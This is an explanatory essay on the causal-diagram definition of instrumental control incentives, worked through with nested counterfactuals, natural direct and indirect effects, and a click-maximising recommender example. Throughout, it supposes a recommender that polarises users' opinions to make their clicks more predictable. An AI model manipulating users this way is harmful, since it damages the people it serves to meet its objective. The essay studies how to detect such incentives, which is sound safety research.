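# Instrumental control incentives: defining what an agent uses as a means by the effect that passes through one variable

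## Background: drawing a decision as a causal diagram

In the causal analysis of decision-making, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable in its surroundings if its decision affects its expected payoff by way of that variable. When an agent's best choice changes something in the world, the concept distinguishes whether that change helped produce the payoff or was only a side effect. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalized this distinction, and most later work starts from that paper.

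One of the two running examples is a recommender system. A website uses a program to pick posts for each user, and its designers have trained the program to get as many clicks as possible. The posts affect clicks in two ways. Users click on well-chosen posts directly, and reading posts also shifts their opinions, which changes what they click on later. Posts that stir up strong emotions might make a user's clicks easier to predict, which would help the program get more of them. The designers are happy for the program to adapt posts to each user's interests, but they do not want it to polarise users to make their clicks more predictable.

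Suppose the program's best policy leaves its users more polarised. This may be a side effect, if these users simply like clicking on political posts and would have clicked just as much had their opinions not changed. Or the clicks may come from the polarisation itself, which the posts produce. If everyone who sees political posts becomes polarised and nobody else does, the two cases will look the same in the website's logs. The forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* describes opinions in the second case as a means to an end, and adds that an amoral company might be content with this while its users would object strongly.

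*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of part of the same work, treats incentives as an imperfect way to predict an agent's behaviour without knowing how the agent works. It assumes only that the agent is smart enough to do what serves its goals. The analyst does, however, need to know the agent's environment. A safe altitude for a helicopter differs from a safe altitude for an aeroplane, so an incentive to climb to one exists only relative to an environment with a particular causal structure. The first step is therefore to write that structure down.

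### Variables, functions and noise

The tool for this is the structural causal model, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. For the recommender, three variables are enough: the posts D, the user's opinion O after reading them, and the clicks U.

D = f_D(E_D)

O = f_O(D, E_O)

U = f_U(D, O, E_U)

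Each E is a noise variable, which stands for everything that affects its variable but that the modeller has left out. E_O might cover the user's temperament and what her brother said at dinner, and E_U might cover whether the phone rang while she was scrolling. The functions also determine a diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function takes it as an input. Here the arrows are D → O, D → U and O → U. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The arrows may never form a loop, so the values can always be worked out in order, causes first.

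All the randomness in such a model comes from the noise variables. Let ε be one complete setting of them. Once ε is fixed, D has a definite value, O follows from D and its own noise, and U follows from D and O. Each ε represents a single case, such as one user on one day, along with every fact about her and the day that the model leaves out. Probabilities are needed only because nobody knows which case is at hand. The probability that O = o is the total probability of all the settings ε for which the functions yield O = o.

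An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. It can therefore affect only X and the variables downstream of X. Intervening differs from learning that X = x. Learning that a user is polarised gives some reason to think that she saw political posts. Setting her opinion with do(O = polarised) removes the equation for O and the arrow from D to O, so her opinion no longer gives any information about the posts. The equation for U stays in place, so her clicks respond to the new opinion in the usual way.

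With the noise held fixed, an intervention also has a definite result in each individual case. The potential response X_d is the value X would take, with the same noise, if the decision were set to d. For example, a user sees political posts and becomes polarised. To find O_d for d = apolitical, we keep her temperament, her brother and everything else in ε the same, replace the political posts with apolitical ones, and compute O again. Any difference between the two runs is due to the posts. For another user, O might be the same in both runs, which would mean the posts made no difference to her opinion. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues, in *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, represent the two runs as a twin graph, with two copies of the ordinary variables and one shared set of noise variables feeding both.

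Two facts about potential responses matter later. First, if no chain of arrows leads from D to X, then X_d = X in every case and for every d. Second, the potential response of the clicks, U_d = f_U(d, O_d, E_U), includes both the direct effect of the new posts and their effect through the new opinion. U_d can therefore show that the choice of posts affects clicks, but not how much of the difference went through opinion. Separating that part requires a nested counterfactual.

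*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) lays out Pearl's reason for requiring exact functions when ordinary statistics uses probabilities. Prediction needs only a joint probability distribution over the variables. Working out the effect of an intervention also needs arrows that point from cause to effect. Working out what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different needs the deterministic functions too, because two models can agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about individual cases.

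Carey (2024) shows this with a sprinkler and a lawn in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Suppose the sprinkler is on half the time, at random. In the first model, 90 per cent of lawns are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the other 10 per cent exactly when it is off. In the second, 80 per cent are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, 10 per cent are always healthy and 10 per cent never are. Under either model, turning the sprinkler on gives a healthy lawn 90 per cent of the time and turning it off gives one 10 per cent of the time, so no experiment with the sprinkler can tell the models apart. (Carey prints 90, 5 and 5 per cent for the second model, which doesn't quite match the first; 80, 10 and 10 does.)

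The two models give different probabilities that a healthy lawn would be healthy with the sprinkler on. Under the first model the probability is 0.9, because one healthy lawn in ten is a contrary one that did well only because the sprinkler was off. Under the second model it is 1. The same could happen with the recommender. A trial that assigned posts at random would show how many users end up polarised under each kind of post, but not which users the posts had changed.

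### Adding an agent

A structural causal model treats all three variables alike, so it doesn't show that the posts are somebody's choice or that the clicks are somebody's goal. Influence diagrams, an older device from decision analysis, add those labels. Analysts drew these diagrams to help people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead use them to predict what a machine-learning system trained to optimise an objective will do.

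A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which each node is marked as a decision, a utility or an ordinary variable. By convention, decisions are drawn as rectangles and utilities as diamonds. In the recommender's diagram, D is the decision, U is the utility and O is an ordinary variable. Utility nodes have real-number values and no outgoing arrows. If there are several, the agent's utility is their sum.

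Every arrow in a causal influence diagram, including the one from opinion to clicks, has to stand for a causal influence. In an ordinary influence diagram, as Carey explains, the arrows need to be causal only downstream of the decision, in the sense that choosing a different policy changes what follows from it. Such a diagram does not in general justify intervening on anything other than the decision. Answering the question about the recommender requires intervening on opinion, because the question is what would happen to clicks if opinion were different while the posts stayed the same.

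Arrows into a decision come from the variables whose values the agent knows when it decides, which are called its observations. The three-variable recommender has no observations, so it chooses posts without observing anything first. Everitt and colleagues also draw a fuller version, in which the user has original opinions before any posts appear and the system has a model of those opinions. The system observes the model but not the original opinions, which influence the model and help shape the user's final opinions.

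A decision context is one particular set of observed values. For example, the system's model of a user might contain the entry "mildly conservative, bored by politics". A policy is a function from observations to a decision, so the agent may decide differently in each context. The policy may also take the decision's own noise, E_D, as an input, which lets the agent randomise.

The diagram contains no quantities. A structural causal influence model is a causal influence diagram with functions and noise specified for everything except the decision, which a policy supplies. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who proposed it in 2002 under the name "functional influence diagram". In the recommender's case, the model contains f_O, f_U and the probabilities of the noise, but leaves out f_D because the analyst wants to study how the agent fills that gap.

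Once the agent picks a policy π, that policy serves as the missing function f_D. Every variable now has a function, so the result is an ordinary structural causal model, which Everitt and colleagues write as M_π. Interventions and potential responses work in M_π as they do in any other structural causal model. Each policy yields a different model, with its own probabilities and expected utility, E_π[U]. An optimal policy maximizes E_π[U]. There may be several optimal policies, since two kinds of post might earn the same number of clicks.

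With a single decision, optimality has a simple form. The observations come before the decision, so the agent's policy cannot affect how often each context arises. The expected utility of a policy is then an average over contexts, weighted by probabilities that the agent has no say in:

E_π[U] = Σ Pr(context) × Σ π(d | context) × E[U_d | context]

Here the first sum runs over contexts and the second over decisions, and π(d | context) is the probability that the policy picks d in that context. The agent maximizes the total by picking a decision with the highest expected U_d in each context that can occur, so it can treat each context as a separate problem. Its choices in contexts with probability zero don't affect the total, so optimal policies can differ there in any way.

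The order of events also matters. Suppose engineers could fix a user's opinion. They could then retrain the recommender, which would adapt its policy to the change, or they could leave its existing policy in place. The two experiments can give different results. Hammond and colleagues' framework covers both. Everitt and colleagues use the second kind to test for an instrumental control incentive. The agent first settles on an optimal policy, which then stays fixed under the hypothetical changes.

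Researchers still use and extend these models. For economic modelling, Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, add inputs with no fixed probabilities and limits on which decisions are feasible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

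### What the framework assumes

Everitt and colleagues limit their analysis to one agent making one decision. This includes supervised learning, where the prediction is the decision, and contextual bandits, where a learner sees some information, picks an option and receives a payoff. A task with many steps also fits if the agent's choice of an entire policy counts as a single decision. However, the analyst then cannot tell which step an incentive belongs to, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge in a later essay on incentives. The alternative is to study one step and assume that the policies at all the others stay fixed, which is doubtful wherever those policies would adapt.

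Every variable, including noise, takes finitely many values, so E_D limits how finely an agent can randomise. Carey mentions that continuous noise would remove this limit but would require some measure theory. The limit matters little for a single decision, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Independent noise is a stronger assumption. Suppose a bad mood worsens a user's opinion and also makes her less likely to click. If the modeller left mood in the noise terms E_O and E_U, they would not be independent. Mood therefore has to be a separate variable, with arrows to opinion and clicks. Anything that influences two variables must be in the diagram, even if nobody can measure it.

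Last, the agent in the model maximises expected utility exactly. Real recommenders only approximate this, and the further a system's policy is from optimal, the less an engineer can infer about its behaviour from an incentive in the model.

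## Changing the decision as seen by one variable only

To separate the two effects that U_d mixes, we need a case in which a user's opinion responds to one set of posts and everything else responds to another. We have to run the model twice to get this, because a single intervention can't produce it. Setting the posts changes them for both opinion and clicks, and setting her opinion to a constant removes the effect the posts would have had on it.

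### Two runs with the same noise

Start with a policy π, which completes the model as M_π, and pick an alternative decision d. Fix one setting ε of the noise. Then:

1. Apply do(D = d), run the model, and record the value of X.
2. Undo that intervention, so that the policy chooses the decision again. Force X to the recorded value, run the model with the same ε, and read off the utility.

The utility in the second run is the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}. In symbols:

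U_{X_d}(ε) = U_x(ε), where x = X_d(ε)

"Nested" means that the result of one intervention is the value we set in another. To get an expected value, we repeat the procedure for every ε and average the results, weighting each by the probability of its ε.

Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose it is not online. The nested counterfactual is then the students' test performance if attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online, while the lecture stayed offline. If online lectures keep some students at home, those students miss the class in this scenario and have no recording to watch.

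The recorded value of X can differ from case to case, so the second run does not set X to the same value for every user. Because ε stays the same, each user gets the opinion she herself would have formed. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, define a similar intervention but draw fresh noise for the counterfactual variables, so they compare averages rather than outcomes for a particular user.

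The second run gives the same utility as the original if d is what the policy already chose, because the recorded value is then the one X already had. The same is true if no chain of arrows leads from D to X, because the decision can't affect X, or if none leads from X to the utility, because forcing X can't change the utility.

### The recommender in numbers

Let D = 1 stand for political posts and D = 0 for apolitical ones, and let O = 1 mean that the user ends up polarised. She does so with probability 0.8 after political posts and 0.2 after apolitical ones. Her clicks are

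U = 3 + 4O − D + E_U

where E_U adds or removes one click with equal probability, so that it averages zero. A polarised user clicks four more times than she otherwise would. Political posts as such cost one click, perhaps because people find them tiresome.

The expected clicks under each decision are:

- apolitical posts: 3 + 4 × 0.2 − 0 = 3.8
- political posts: 3 + 4 × 0.8 − 1 = 5.2

The program observes nothing before it chooses, so its optimal policy is to show everyone political posts. Now let opinion alone respond as though the posts had been apolitical. Users are polarised with probability 0.2, but the posts on the screen are still political and still cost a click:

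E[U_{O_0}] = 3 + 4 × 0.2 − 1 = 2.8

Political posts earn 1.4 more clicks in total than apolitical ones. Their effect through opinion adds 5.2 − 2.8 = 2.4 clicks, and their direct effect is 2.8 − 3.8 = −1. If political posts had affected opinions the same way apolitical posts do, the program would have earned more clicks by showing apolitical posts.

The probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 don't determine what happens to each individual. One way to fill in f_O is to assume three kinds of user, as in this table, which averages out E_U.

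| Kind of user | Share | O if D = 0 | O if D = 1 | Clicks if D = 0 | Clicks if D = 1 | Clicks if D = 1 but opinion responds to D = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarised whatever she sees | 20% | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Polarised only by political posts | 60% | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Never polarised | 20% | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

The last two columns differ only for the middle group. Each of these users makes four fewer clicks when her opinion responds to apolitical posts. The group is 60 per cent of users, so the averages differ by 2.4 clicks. Different assumptions about individuals, for example that political posts calm a few users, would change the rows. The averages would stay the same if the probabilities stayed at 0.2 and 0.8, because the noise in clicks is independent of the noise in opinion.

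### How U_{X_d} differs from U_x and U_d

The total effect of switching to apolitical posts is the change from U to U_d, which lowers the average from 5.2 to 3.8. This effect includes the click that the program regains by dropping political posts. In U_{O_0} the posts stay political, so the program doesn't regain that click, and the average falls to 2.8.

A plain intervention U_x sets opinion to the same constant for everyone. With political posts on the screen, do(O = 0) gives 2 clicks on average and do(O = 1) gives 6. The difference measures how much opinion affects clicks, but it doesn't depend on whether the posts can change opinion. A user in the table's first row is polarised whatever she sees. Under do(O = 0) her clicks drop from 6 to 2, although no choice of posts would have given her that opinion. Under U_{O_0} they stay at 6.

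The contrast is sharper for a variable the program can't influence. Suppose the modeller represents the user's temperament as a separate variable instead of including it in the noise. Giving every user an excitable temperament might raise clicks a great deal, so U_x could be far from U. But the choice of posts doesn't affect temperament, so U_{X_d} = U for every d.

In U_d, the decision changes to d everywhere in the model. In U_x, X is set to x regardless of how the decision would affect it. In U_{X_d}, X takes the value it would have under decision d, but the decision stays as it was for everything else.

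### Natural direct and indirect effects

The construction comes from epidemiology, where researchers often want to know how a treatment works as well as whether it works. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) studied how to separate the direct effects of an exposure from those that pass through an intermediate variable. The review *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* compares the paper's place in this field to that of *On the Origin of Species* in evolutionary biology.

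Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, explain the idea with an imaginary trial. A programme gets smokers to quit, and quitting reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. One way to measure how much of the fall in heart attacks does not go through blood pressure is to compare two outcomes for the same people. In the first, they quit, but each person's blood pressure is what it would have been had they gone on smoking. In the second, they go on smoking. Robins and Greenland called the average difference between these outcomes the pure direct effect.

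Judea Pearl took up the definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) and, as *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) records, replaced "pure" with "natural". Let U(d, X_{d'}) be the utility when the decision is d but X responds as though it were d'. For a change from a reference decision d* to another decision d, the two average effects are:

natural direct effect = E[U(d, X_{d*})] − E[U_{d*}]

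natural indirect effect = E[U(d*, X_d)] − E[U_{d*}]

The direct effect is the effect of changing the decision while X keeps the value it would have had under the original decision. The indirect effect is the effect of changing X to the value it would have under the new decision, while the decision itself stays the same.

Pearl needed the nested form because the usual method of isolating an effect works only for direct effects. An experimenter can hold the intermediate variable constant and vary the treatment, which gives what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect. The indirect effect can't be isolated this way, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to hold constant. In a book published the year before, Pearl had concluded that the idea of an indirect effect had no operational meaning. The 2001 paper defines the indirect effect by keeping the treatment fixed and setting the intermediate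 variable to the value it would have taken had the treatment changed.

One of Pearl's examples shows that such an arrangement can occur in practice. A firm might want to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing it had made decision d. The competitor would react as though the firm had chosen d, while the firm carried on as before. The firm's resulting gain or loss is the indirect effect of d through the competitor's reaction. If the firm instead carried out d but hid it, so that the competitor reacted as though nothing had happened, the gain or loss would be the direct effect.

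Nobody can arrange this for an individual user who saw political posts, because finding out what her opinion would have been under apolitical posts would require showing her those instead of political ones. Robins and colleagues call this kind of quantity a cross-world counterfactual. Researchers can sometimes still recover averages over many users from data, under assumptions about the noise.

Everitt and colleagues equate the difference between U_{X_d} and U with Pearl's natural indirect effect, taking the policy's own decision as the reference. For the optimal recommender, the reference is D = 1 and the alternative is D = 0, so the natural indirect effect is 2.8 − 5.2 = −2.4. The effect is negative because the change is from political to apolitical posts.

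Pearl's formula differs slightly because it fixes both decisions as constants, while in U_{X_d} the decision keeps whatever value the policy gives it, which may vary with the context or with chance. Gong and Zhu point out this distinction. Suppose a policy showed political posts to a random half of users and averaged 4.5 clicks. If everyone's opinion responded as if they had seen apolitical posts, the half who did see them would still average 3.8 clicks and the other half would average 2.8, for a mean of 3.3. The drop is 1.2, half of 2.4, because the change in posts affects the opinions of only half the users. The two versions are the same for a policy that always makes the same decision.

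### Which paths run through X

Real systems have more than one intermediate variable, so it matters which causal paths "through X" includes. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), the natural indirect effect covers every path on which X transmits the effect, and the natural direct effect covers all the others.

We can add the time T that a user spends on the site to the recommender's diagram. Posts affect T, and T affects both her opinion and her clicks. In the first run, under do(D = d), T changes, and opinion responds to both the new posts and the new T. In the second run, T goes back to its value under the policy, because T is not downstream of opinion. The effect through opinion therefore includes the paths D → O → U and D → T → O → U, but excludes D → T → U. Variables downstream of opinion respond to the forced opinion in the second run, so if polarised users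 bring in friends who also click, those clicks count.

Pearl's paper also defines effects along narrower sets of paths. The analyst chooses which arrows of the diagram to keep active. Each function takes its usual inputs along those arrows, and for every other arrow it takes the value that input would have had under the reference decision d*. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when the decision goes from d* to d in this altered model.

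Suppose we want only the effect that runs from posts to time on the site, then to opinion, then to clicks. To keep the equations short, let posts affect clicks only by way of T and O. Pearl works through a diagram with the same arrows. The altered model is:

T = f_T(d, E_T)

O = f_O(T, d*, E_O)

U = f_U(T*, O, E_U), where T* = f_T(d*, E_T)

Opinion receives the new time on the site but the old posts, while clicks receive the new opinion but the old time on the site. T has two values at once, one for each arrow that leaves it, so no intervention that sets T to a single value could isolate this path. The natural indirect effect through X is the special case in which the live arrows are all those on paths from D to U through X.

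*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses the general definition to train agents on selected effects of their actions.

An analyst can measure the effect through X without including the variables on the other paths in the diagram. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, discusses an old example from philosophy, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. We can measure the effect through pregnancy with a diagram that leaves out the chemical, because when we hold the pill at its reference value, the chemical takes the value it would have had anyway. But if a left-out variable also affected pregnancy, it would be a common cause of pregnancy and thrombosis, and the diagram would have to include it.

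### When the parts do not add up

In the recommender, the indirect effect of 2.4 and the direct effect of −1 add up to the total effect because clicks are a sum. Polarisation adds four clicks whichever posts a user sees, and political posts reduce clicks by one whatever her opinion. Weinberger gives the general rule for linear models. If X = aD + noise and U = bX + cD + noise, the indirect effect is ab, the direct effect is c and the total is ab + c. In the recommender, a is the 0.6 rise in the probability of polarisation, b is 4 and c is −1.

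This stops working when the decision and X interact, meaning that the effect of one on the utility depends on the value of the other. The simplest example is

X = D

U = D × X

Pearl describes a patient who fits these equations. A drug gives him a headache, so he takes aspirin if and only if he takes the drug. The drug cures him only if he takes aspirin with it. Let D = 1 mean that he takes the drug, X = 1 that he takes aspirin, and U = 1 that he recovers.

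The next table lists the utility for each combination of decisions. Its last column covers a case that Weinberger raises, in which either path alone is enough. In that case X again equals D, but U is 1 if D or X is 1.

| Decision that affects U directly | Decision that X responds to | Recommender, average | Both needed, U = D × X | Either enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 6.2 | 0 | 1 |
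| 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the baseline, the patient does not take the drug. If he takes only the aspirin that the drug would have led him to take, he doesn't recover, so the indirect effect is zero. If he takes the drug but no more aspirin than before, he doesn't recover either, so the direct effect is also zero. If he takes both the drug and the extra aspirin it leads him to take, he recovers, so the total effect is 1 even though the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.

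When the patient is already on the drug, taking away only the aspirin lowers U from 1 to 0, and so does taking away only the drug. These two effects of −1 sum to −2, although stopping the treatment altogether lowers U by only 1. So the indirect effect is zero when the reference is D = 0 and nonzero when it is D = 1.

An exact decomposition exists, but it mixes the two reference points. Pearl proves that the total effect of going from d* to d equals the direct effect of going from d* to d minus the indirect effect of going back from d to d*. For the patient, this gives 0 − (−1) = 1. Robins and colleagues write the same split as a pure direct effect plus a total indirect effect, and also give a second split into a total direct effect plus a pure indirect effect.

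The split of the recommender's 1.4 was of the first kind. It compared 5.2 with 2.8 for opinion and 2.8 with 3.8 for the rest, so the two parts would have added up to the total for any function f_U. Because f_U is a plain sum here, the effect through opinion is also the same from the other starting point. With apolitical posts on the screen and opinion responding to political ones, users click 6.2 times on average, which is 2.4 more than 3.8, just as 5.2 is 2.4 more than 2.8.

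Weinberger calls the effects measured from these two starting points sufficient and necessary effects. For a sufficient effect, we start from the default and let a change through along one path only. For a necessary effect, we start from the changed state and remove what one path contributed. Weinberger argues that when the paths interact, it is misleading to read these effects as shares of a total. Each describes how a path would transmit a particular change if the other paths did not transmit it.

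U_{X_d} starts from the policy's decision, so whether there is any effect can depend on the policy. Suppose polarised users click more only on political posts, so that expected clicks are 3 + 4DO − D. Political posts still earn 5.2 clicks, and apolitical posts now earn 3. If the policy shows apolitical posts, letting opinion alone respond to political ones leaves expected clicks at 3. If it shows political posts, which are optimal, letting opinion alone respond to apolitical ones lowers expected clicks from 5.2 to 2.8.

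The opposite error is also possible. In the last column of the table, if the policy chooses D = 0, letting X alone respond to D = 1 raises U from 0 to 1. Under the optimal policy, D = 1, letting X alone respond to D = 0 leaves U at 1 because the direct path is enough. Everitt and colleagues evaluate the effect at optimal policies rather than at a default because they want to know what an agent's best policy gains through X.

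## The definition, clause by clause

Everitt and colleagues build their definition on this comparison between U_{X_d} and U. In a model with one decision, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X in decision context pa if, for all optimal policies π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

The letters pa stand for the values of the decision's parents, which are the agent's observations. The right side is the utility that an optimal agent expects in that context. The left side is the utility it would expect if X alone responded as though the agent had chosen d.

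The recommender meets this condition. It observes nothing, so its only context is the empty one. Its only optimal policy is to show everyone political posts. If d is apolitical posts, the left side is 2.8 clicks and the right side is 5.2, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. If polarisation were only a side effect, the two sides would be equal and there would be no incentive.

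### Three wordings

Carey and colleagues published the first version in 2020 and called it a "control incentive". It required that for every optimal policy there be some context with positive probability, and some alternative decision d, for which the two expectations differ. The name became "instrumental control incentive" in 2021, which makes it clearer that the agent controls X as a means and not by accident. The 2021 definition also puts the context first, so that an incentive exists in a particular context, and omits the words that introduced d.

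In the 2024 thesis, Carey keeps the 2021 wording but replaces the single variable X with a set of variables W. Carey and four co-authors also prepared the chapter containing this definition as a journal article, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*.

### Which alternative decision?

Without a quantifier on d, the formula could mean that the two expectations differ for every d, for some d that may vary from policy to policy, or for the same d under every optimal policy.

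The definition can't require a change for every d, because nothing changes when d is the decision the policy already makes. There is always an optimal deterministic policy, so under that requirement there would never be an incentive on anything.

Whether d may vary with the policy is a harder question. Suppose Ann picks one of two cafés, and her calendar automatically invites her friend Ben to the same one. D is the café Ann goes to, X is the café Ben goes to, and U is 1 if they meet:

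X = D

U = 1 if X = D, and 0 otherwise

They meet whichever café Ann picks, so every policy is optimal. The table shows the utility if Ben alone responds to a different choice.

| Ann's policy | U if Ben responds to D = 0 | U if Ben responds to D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to café 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go to café 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row contains a 0, so under either policy there is a d that changes the utility. But neither column is all 0s, so no single d changes the utility under both policies. There is therefore an incentive on Ben's whereabouts if d may vary with the policy, but not if the same d must change the utility under every policy.

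Ann relies on Ben turning up where she does, which is an obvious means to her end, so the definition should count it as an incentive. The 2020 wording does so because it introduces d after the policy. Carey and colleagues keep that order in a footnote for readers who know causal mediation, where the condition is that, under all optimal policies, some alternative decision in some context has a nonzero average natural indirect effect through X. It makes sense to read the later versions the same way.

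The order doesn't matter if all optimal policies make the same decision in the context. This is true of the recommender and of most models in which no two decisions tie for best.

### One context at a time

An incentive can exist in some contexts and not in others. Suppose the recommender could observe which of the three kinds of user it has. It would still show political posts to users who are polarised only by those posts. It would have an incentive on their opinions, because they would click 2 times instead of 6 if their opinions alone responded as if the posts were apolitical. It would show apolitical posts to the other two kinds, whose opinions don't depend on the posts, and would have no incentive on their opinions.

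The program now averages 5.6 clicks instead of 5.2, and it has an incentive to influence opinions only where it can change them. An engineer who wants to know which users are at risk would learn more from these three answers than from a single answer for the whole model.

By contrast, Carey and colleagues gave a single answer in 2020, under which there is an incentive on X if every optimal policy has some context in which the condition holds. For a single decision, this is equivalent to requiring one context that works for all optimal policies, even though the definition lets each policy have a different one. To see why, suppose that for each context there were an optimal policy under which changing d made no difference there. Because the agent can treat each context as a separate problem, it could combine these policies by following, in each context, the one under which changing d makes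 no difference. The combined policy would also be optimal, and the condition would fail in every context, so there would be no incentive under the 2020 definition. The 2020 incentive therefore exists exactly when the 2021 incentive exists in at least one context that can occur, provided both definitions let d vary with the policy.

Contexts that can't occur have to be left out, because conditional expectations are undefined there.

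### Why all optimal policies

Often there is more than one best way to do something. Suppose a user either clicks or doesn't, and the program can show her apolitical posts (D = 0), political posts (D = 1) or posts about her hobby (D = 2). Political posts polarise her, and she clicks if she is polarised. She also clicks on anything about her hobby, whatever her opinions:

X = 1 if D = 1, and 0 otherwise

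U = 1 if X = 1 or D = 2, and 0 otherwise

Political posts and hobby posts both get the click, so showing either is optimal. Showing political posts depends on her opinion, because she wouldn't click if her opinion responded as though the posts were apolitical, but hobby posts get the click however her opinion responds. Since one optimal policy doesn't need her opinion (X), there is no instrumental control incentive on X.

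This fits the idea that an incentive comes from the task and not from one agent's habits. Carey makes the same distinction about fairness. A program that predicts students' grades might treat students differently by gender under some policies, but the task gives it an incentive to do so only if every optimal policy does. Carey and colleagues think this helps designers, who can assess a training method instead of inspecting each model it produces.

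The drawback is that the absence of an incentive offers limited reassurance. In the hobby example, training might well produce the program that shows political posts, since it scores just as highly. That program would polarise the user and use her polarisation to get the click. The absence of an incentive means only that the program didn't have to do this to score as highly as possible.

Whether there is an incentive can also depend on very small differences in utility. If a click on a hobby post were worth 0.99 instead of 1, the only optimal policy would be to show political posts, and there would be an incentive on opinion. At 1.01, the only optimal policy would be to show hobby posts, and there would be no incentive on opinion. A real system that only approximates the best policy might behave the same way in all three cases.

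The incentive also depends on the word "or" in the formula for U. Suppose instead that the clicks add up, so the user clicks once if she is polarised and once more if the posts are about her hobby. Showing either political posts or hobby posts still gets one click, and both policies are still optimal. But if the program shows hobby posts and only her opinion responds as if they were political, she now clicks twice. If it shows political posts and only her opinion responds as if they were apolitical, she doesn't click. Each optimal policy therefore has some d that changes the utility, so there is an incentive on opinion, even though a program could get the maximum utility without influencing it.

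This is a problem for the reading that suits Ann and Ben. If one d had to work for all optimal policies, there would be no incentive in the hobby case, because none of the three options (apolitical, political or hobby posts) works as d for both policies. That answer seems right. So neither order of "every policy" and "some d" gives the intuitive answer in both cases. The problem in the hobby case comes from the ≠ sign, which counts a gain the agent is missing as well as a loss it would suffer.

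### Why one variable may not be enough

A single decision can also reach the same goal by two routes at once. Suppose a post makes a user both angry and afraid, and either feeling is enough to make her click:

X1 = D

X2 = D

U = max(X1, X2)

The best policy is to show the post, D = 1, which gets the click. If her anger alone responds as though the program had not shown the post, she is still afraid and still clicks. The same is true with anger and fear swapped. So there is no instrumental control incentive on either, and an auditor who checked the variables one by one would approve both, even though the program gets its click only by upsetting her.

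Carey's version with sets catches this. There is an incentive on a set of variables W in context pa if, for all optimal policies,

E_π*[U_{W_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

The two runs are the same as for one variable, except that all the variables in W take their recorded values together. When anger and fear both respond to D = 0, the user doesn't click, so there is an incentive on the pair.

Considering sets of variables also helps in the hobby example, where there are two ways to get a click. Let Y be the user's interest, which is 1 if she sees hobby posts and 0 otherwise, and let U be the larger of X and Y. There is no incentive on opinion alone or interest alone, because for each variable one optimal policy gets the click without using it. But if both variables respond as they would to apolitical posts, neither optimal policy gets the click. There is therefore an incentive on the pair, which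 means that an optimal program has to use at least one of the two variables but doesn't determine which.

The reverse can happen as well, with an incentive on each variable but none on the set. Suppose a supplier pays a shop £1 to run a promotion, which also leads to £1 of extra sales and £1 of extra refunds:

U = D + X1 − X2, where X1 = D and X2 = D

The shop earns £1 with the promotion and nothing without it. If sales alone responded as though there were no promotion, the shop would earn £0, and if refunds alone did, it would earn £2. Both amounts differ from £1, so there is an incentive on sales and an incentive on refunds. But if sales and refunds both responded as though there were no promotion, their effects would cancel and the shop would still earn £1, so there is no incentive on the pair.

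An analyst therefore can't work out whether there is an incentive on a set by checking each member separately. Ten variables form 1,023 non-empty sets, and in principle each might need its own check. An incentive on a set also doesn't mean that every member contributes to it. In the recommender example, there is an incentive on the set {opinion, temperament} because there is one on opinion, even though no choice of posts affects anyone's temperament. Some definitions of intent deal with this by considering only minimal sets, from which no variable could be dropped, but Carey's definition of the incentive doesn't require this.

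Using a set of variables doesn't help when the second route is a direct arrow from the decision to the utility, because that arrow has no variable on it to include.

### Expected utility

The two sides of the formula are averages over all the noise that is consistent with the context. So X may make a difference to every single user without there being an incentive on it. Suppose political posts earn two clicks directly and also change users' moods, which makes half of them click once more and the other half once less:

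X = D × E_X, where E_X is +1 or −1 with equal probability

U = 2D + X

Political posts are the best choice because they average two clicks, while apolitical posts average none. If the posts were political but mood responded as if they were apolitical, each user's clicks would rise or fall by one, and the average would still be two. There is therefore no instrumental control incentive on mood. This seems reasonable for an agent that cares only about expected utility, since its effect on mood gains it nothing on average and so can't be part of the reason for showing political posts.

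If the program can also observe which half a user belongs to, it still shows everyone the same posts, because political posts earn three clicks from one half and one from the other, while apolitical posts earn none from either. But there is now an incentive on mood in both contexts. If mood responded as it would to apolitical posts, clicks would fall from three to two in one context and rise from one to two in the other. Without the observation, these two effects cancelled out in the average.

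Carey and colleagues also defined a response incentive, which concerns the variables that an agent's decision has to respond to and doesn't rely on averages. A response incentive on X requires that, under every optimal policy, an intervention on X would change the decision in at least one setting of the noise. Opposite changes in other settings can't cancel that change.

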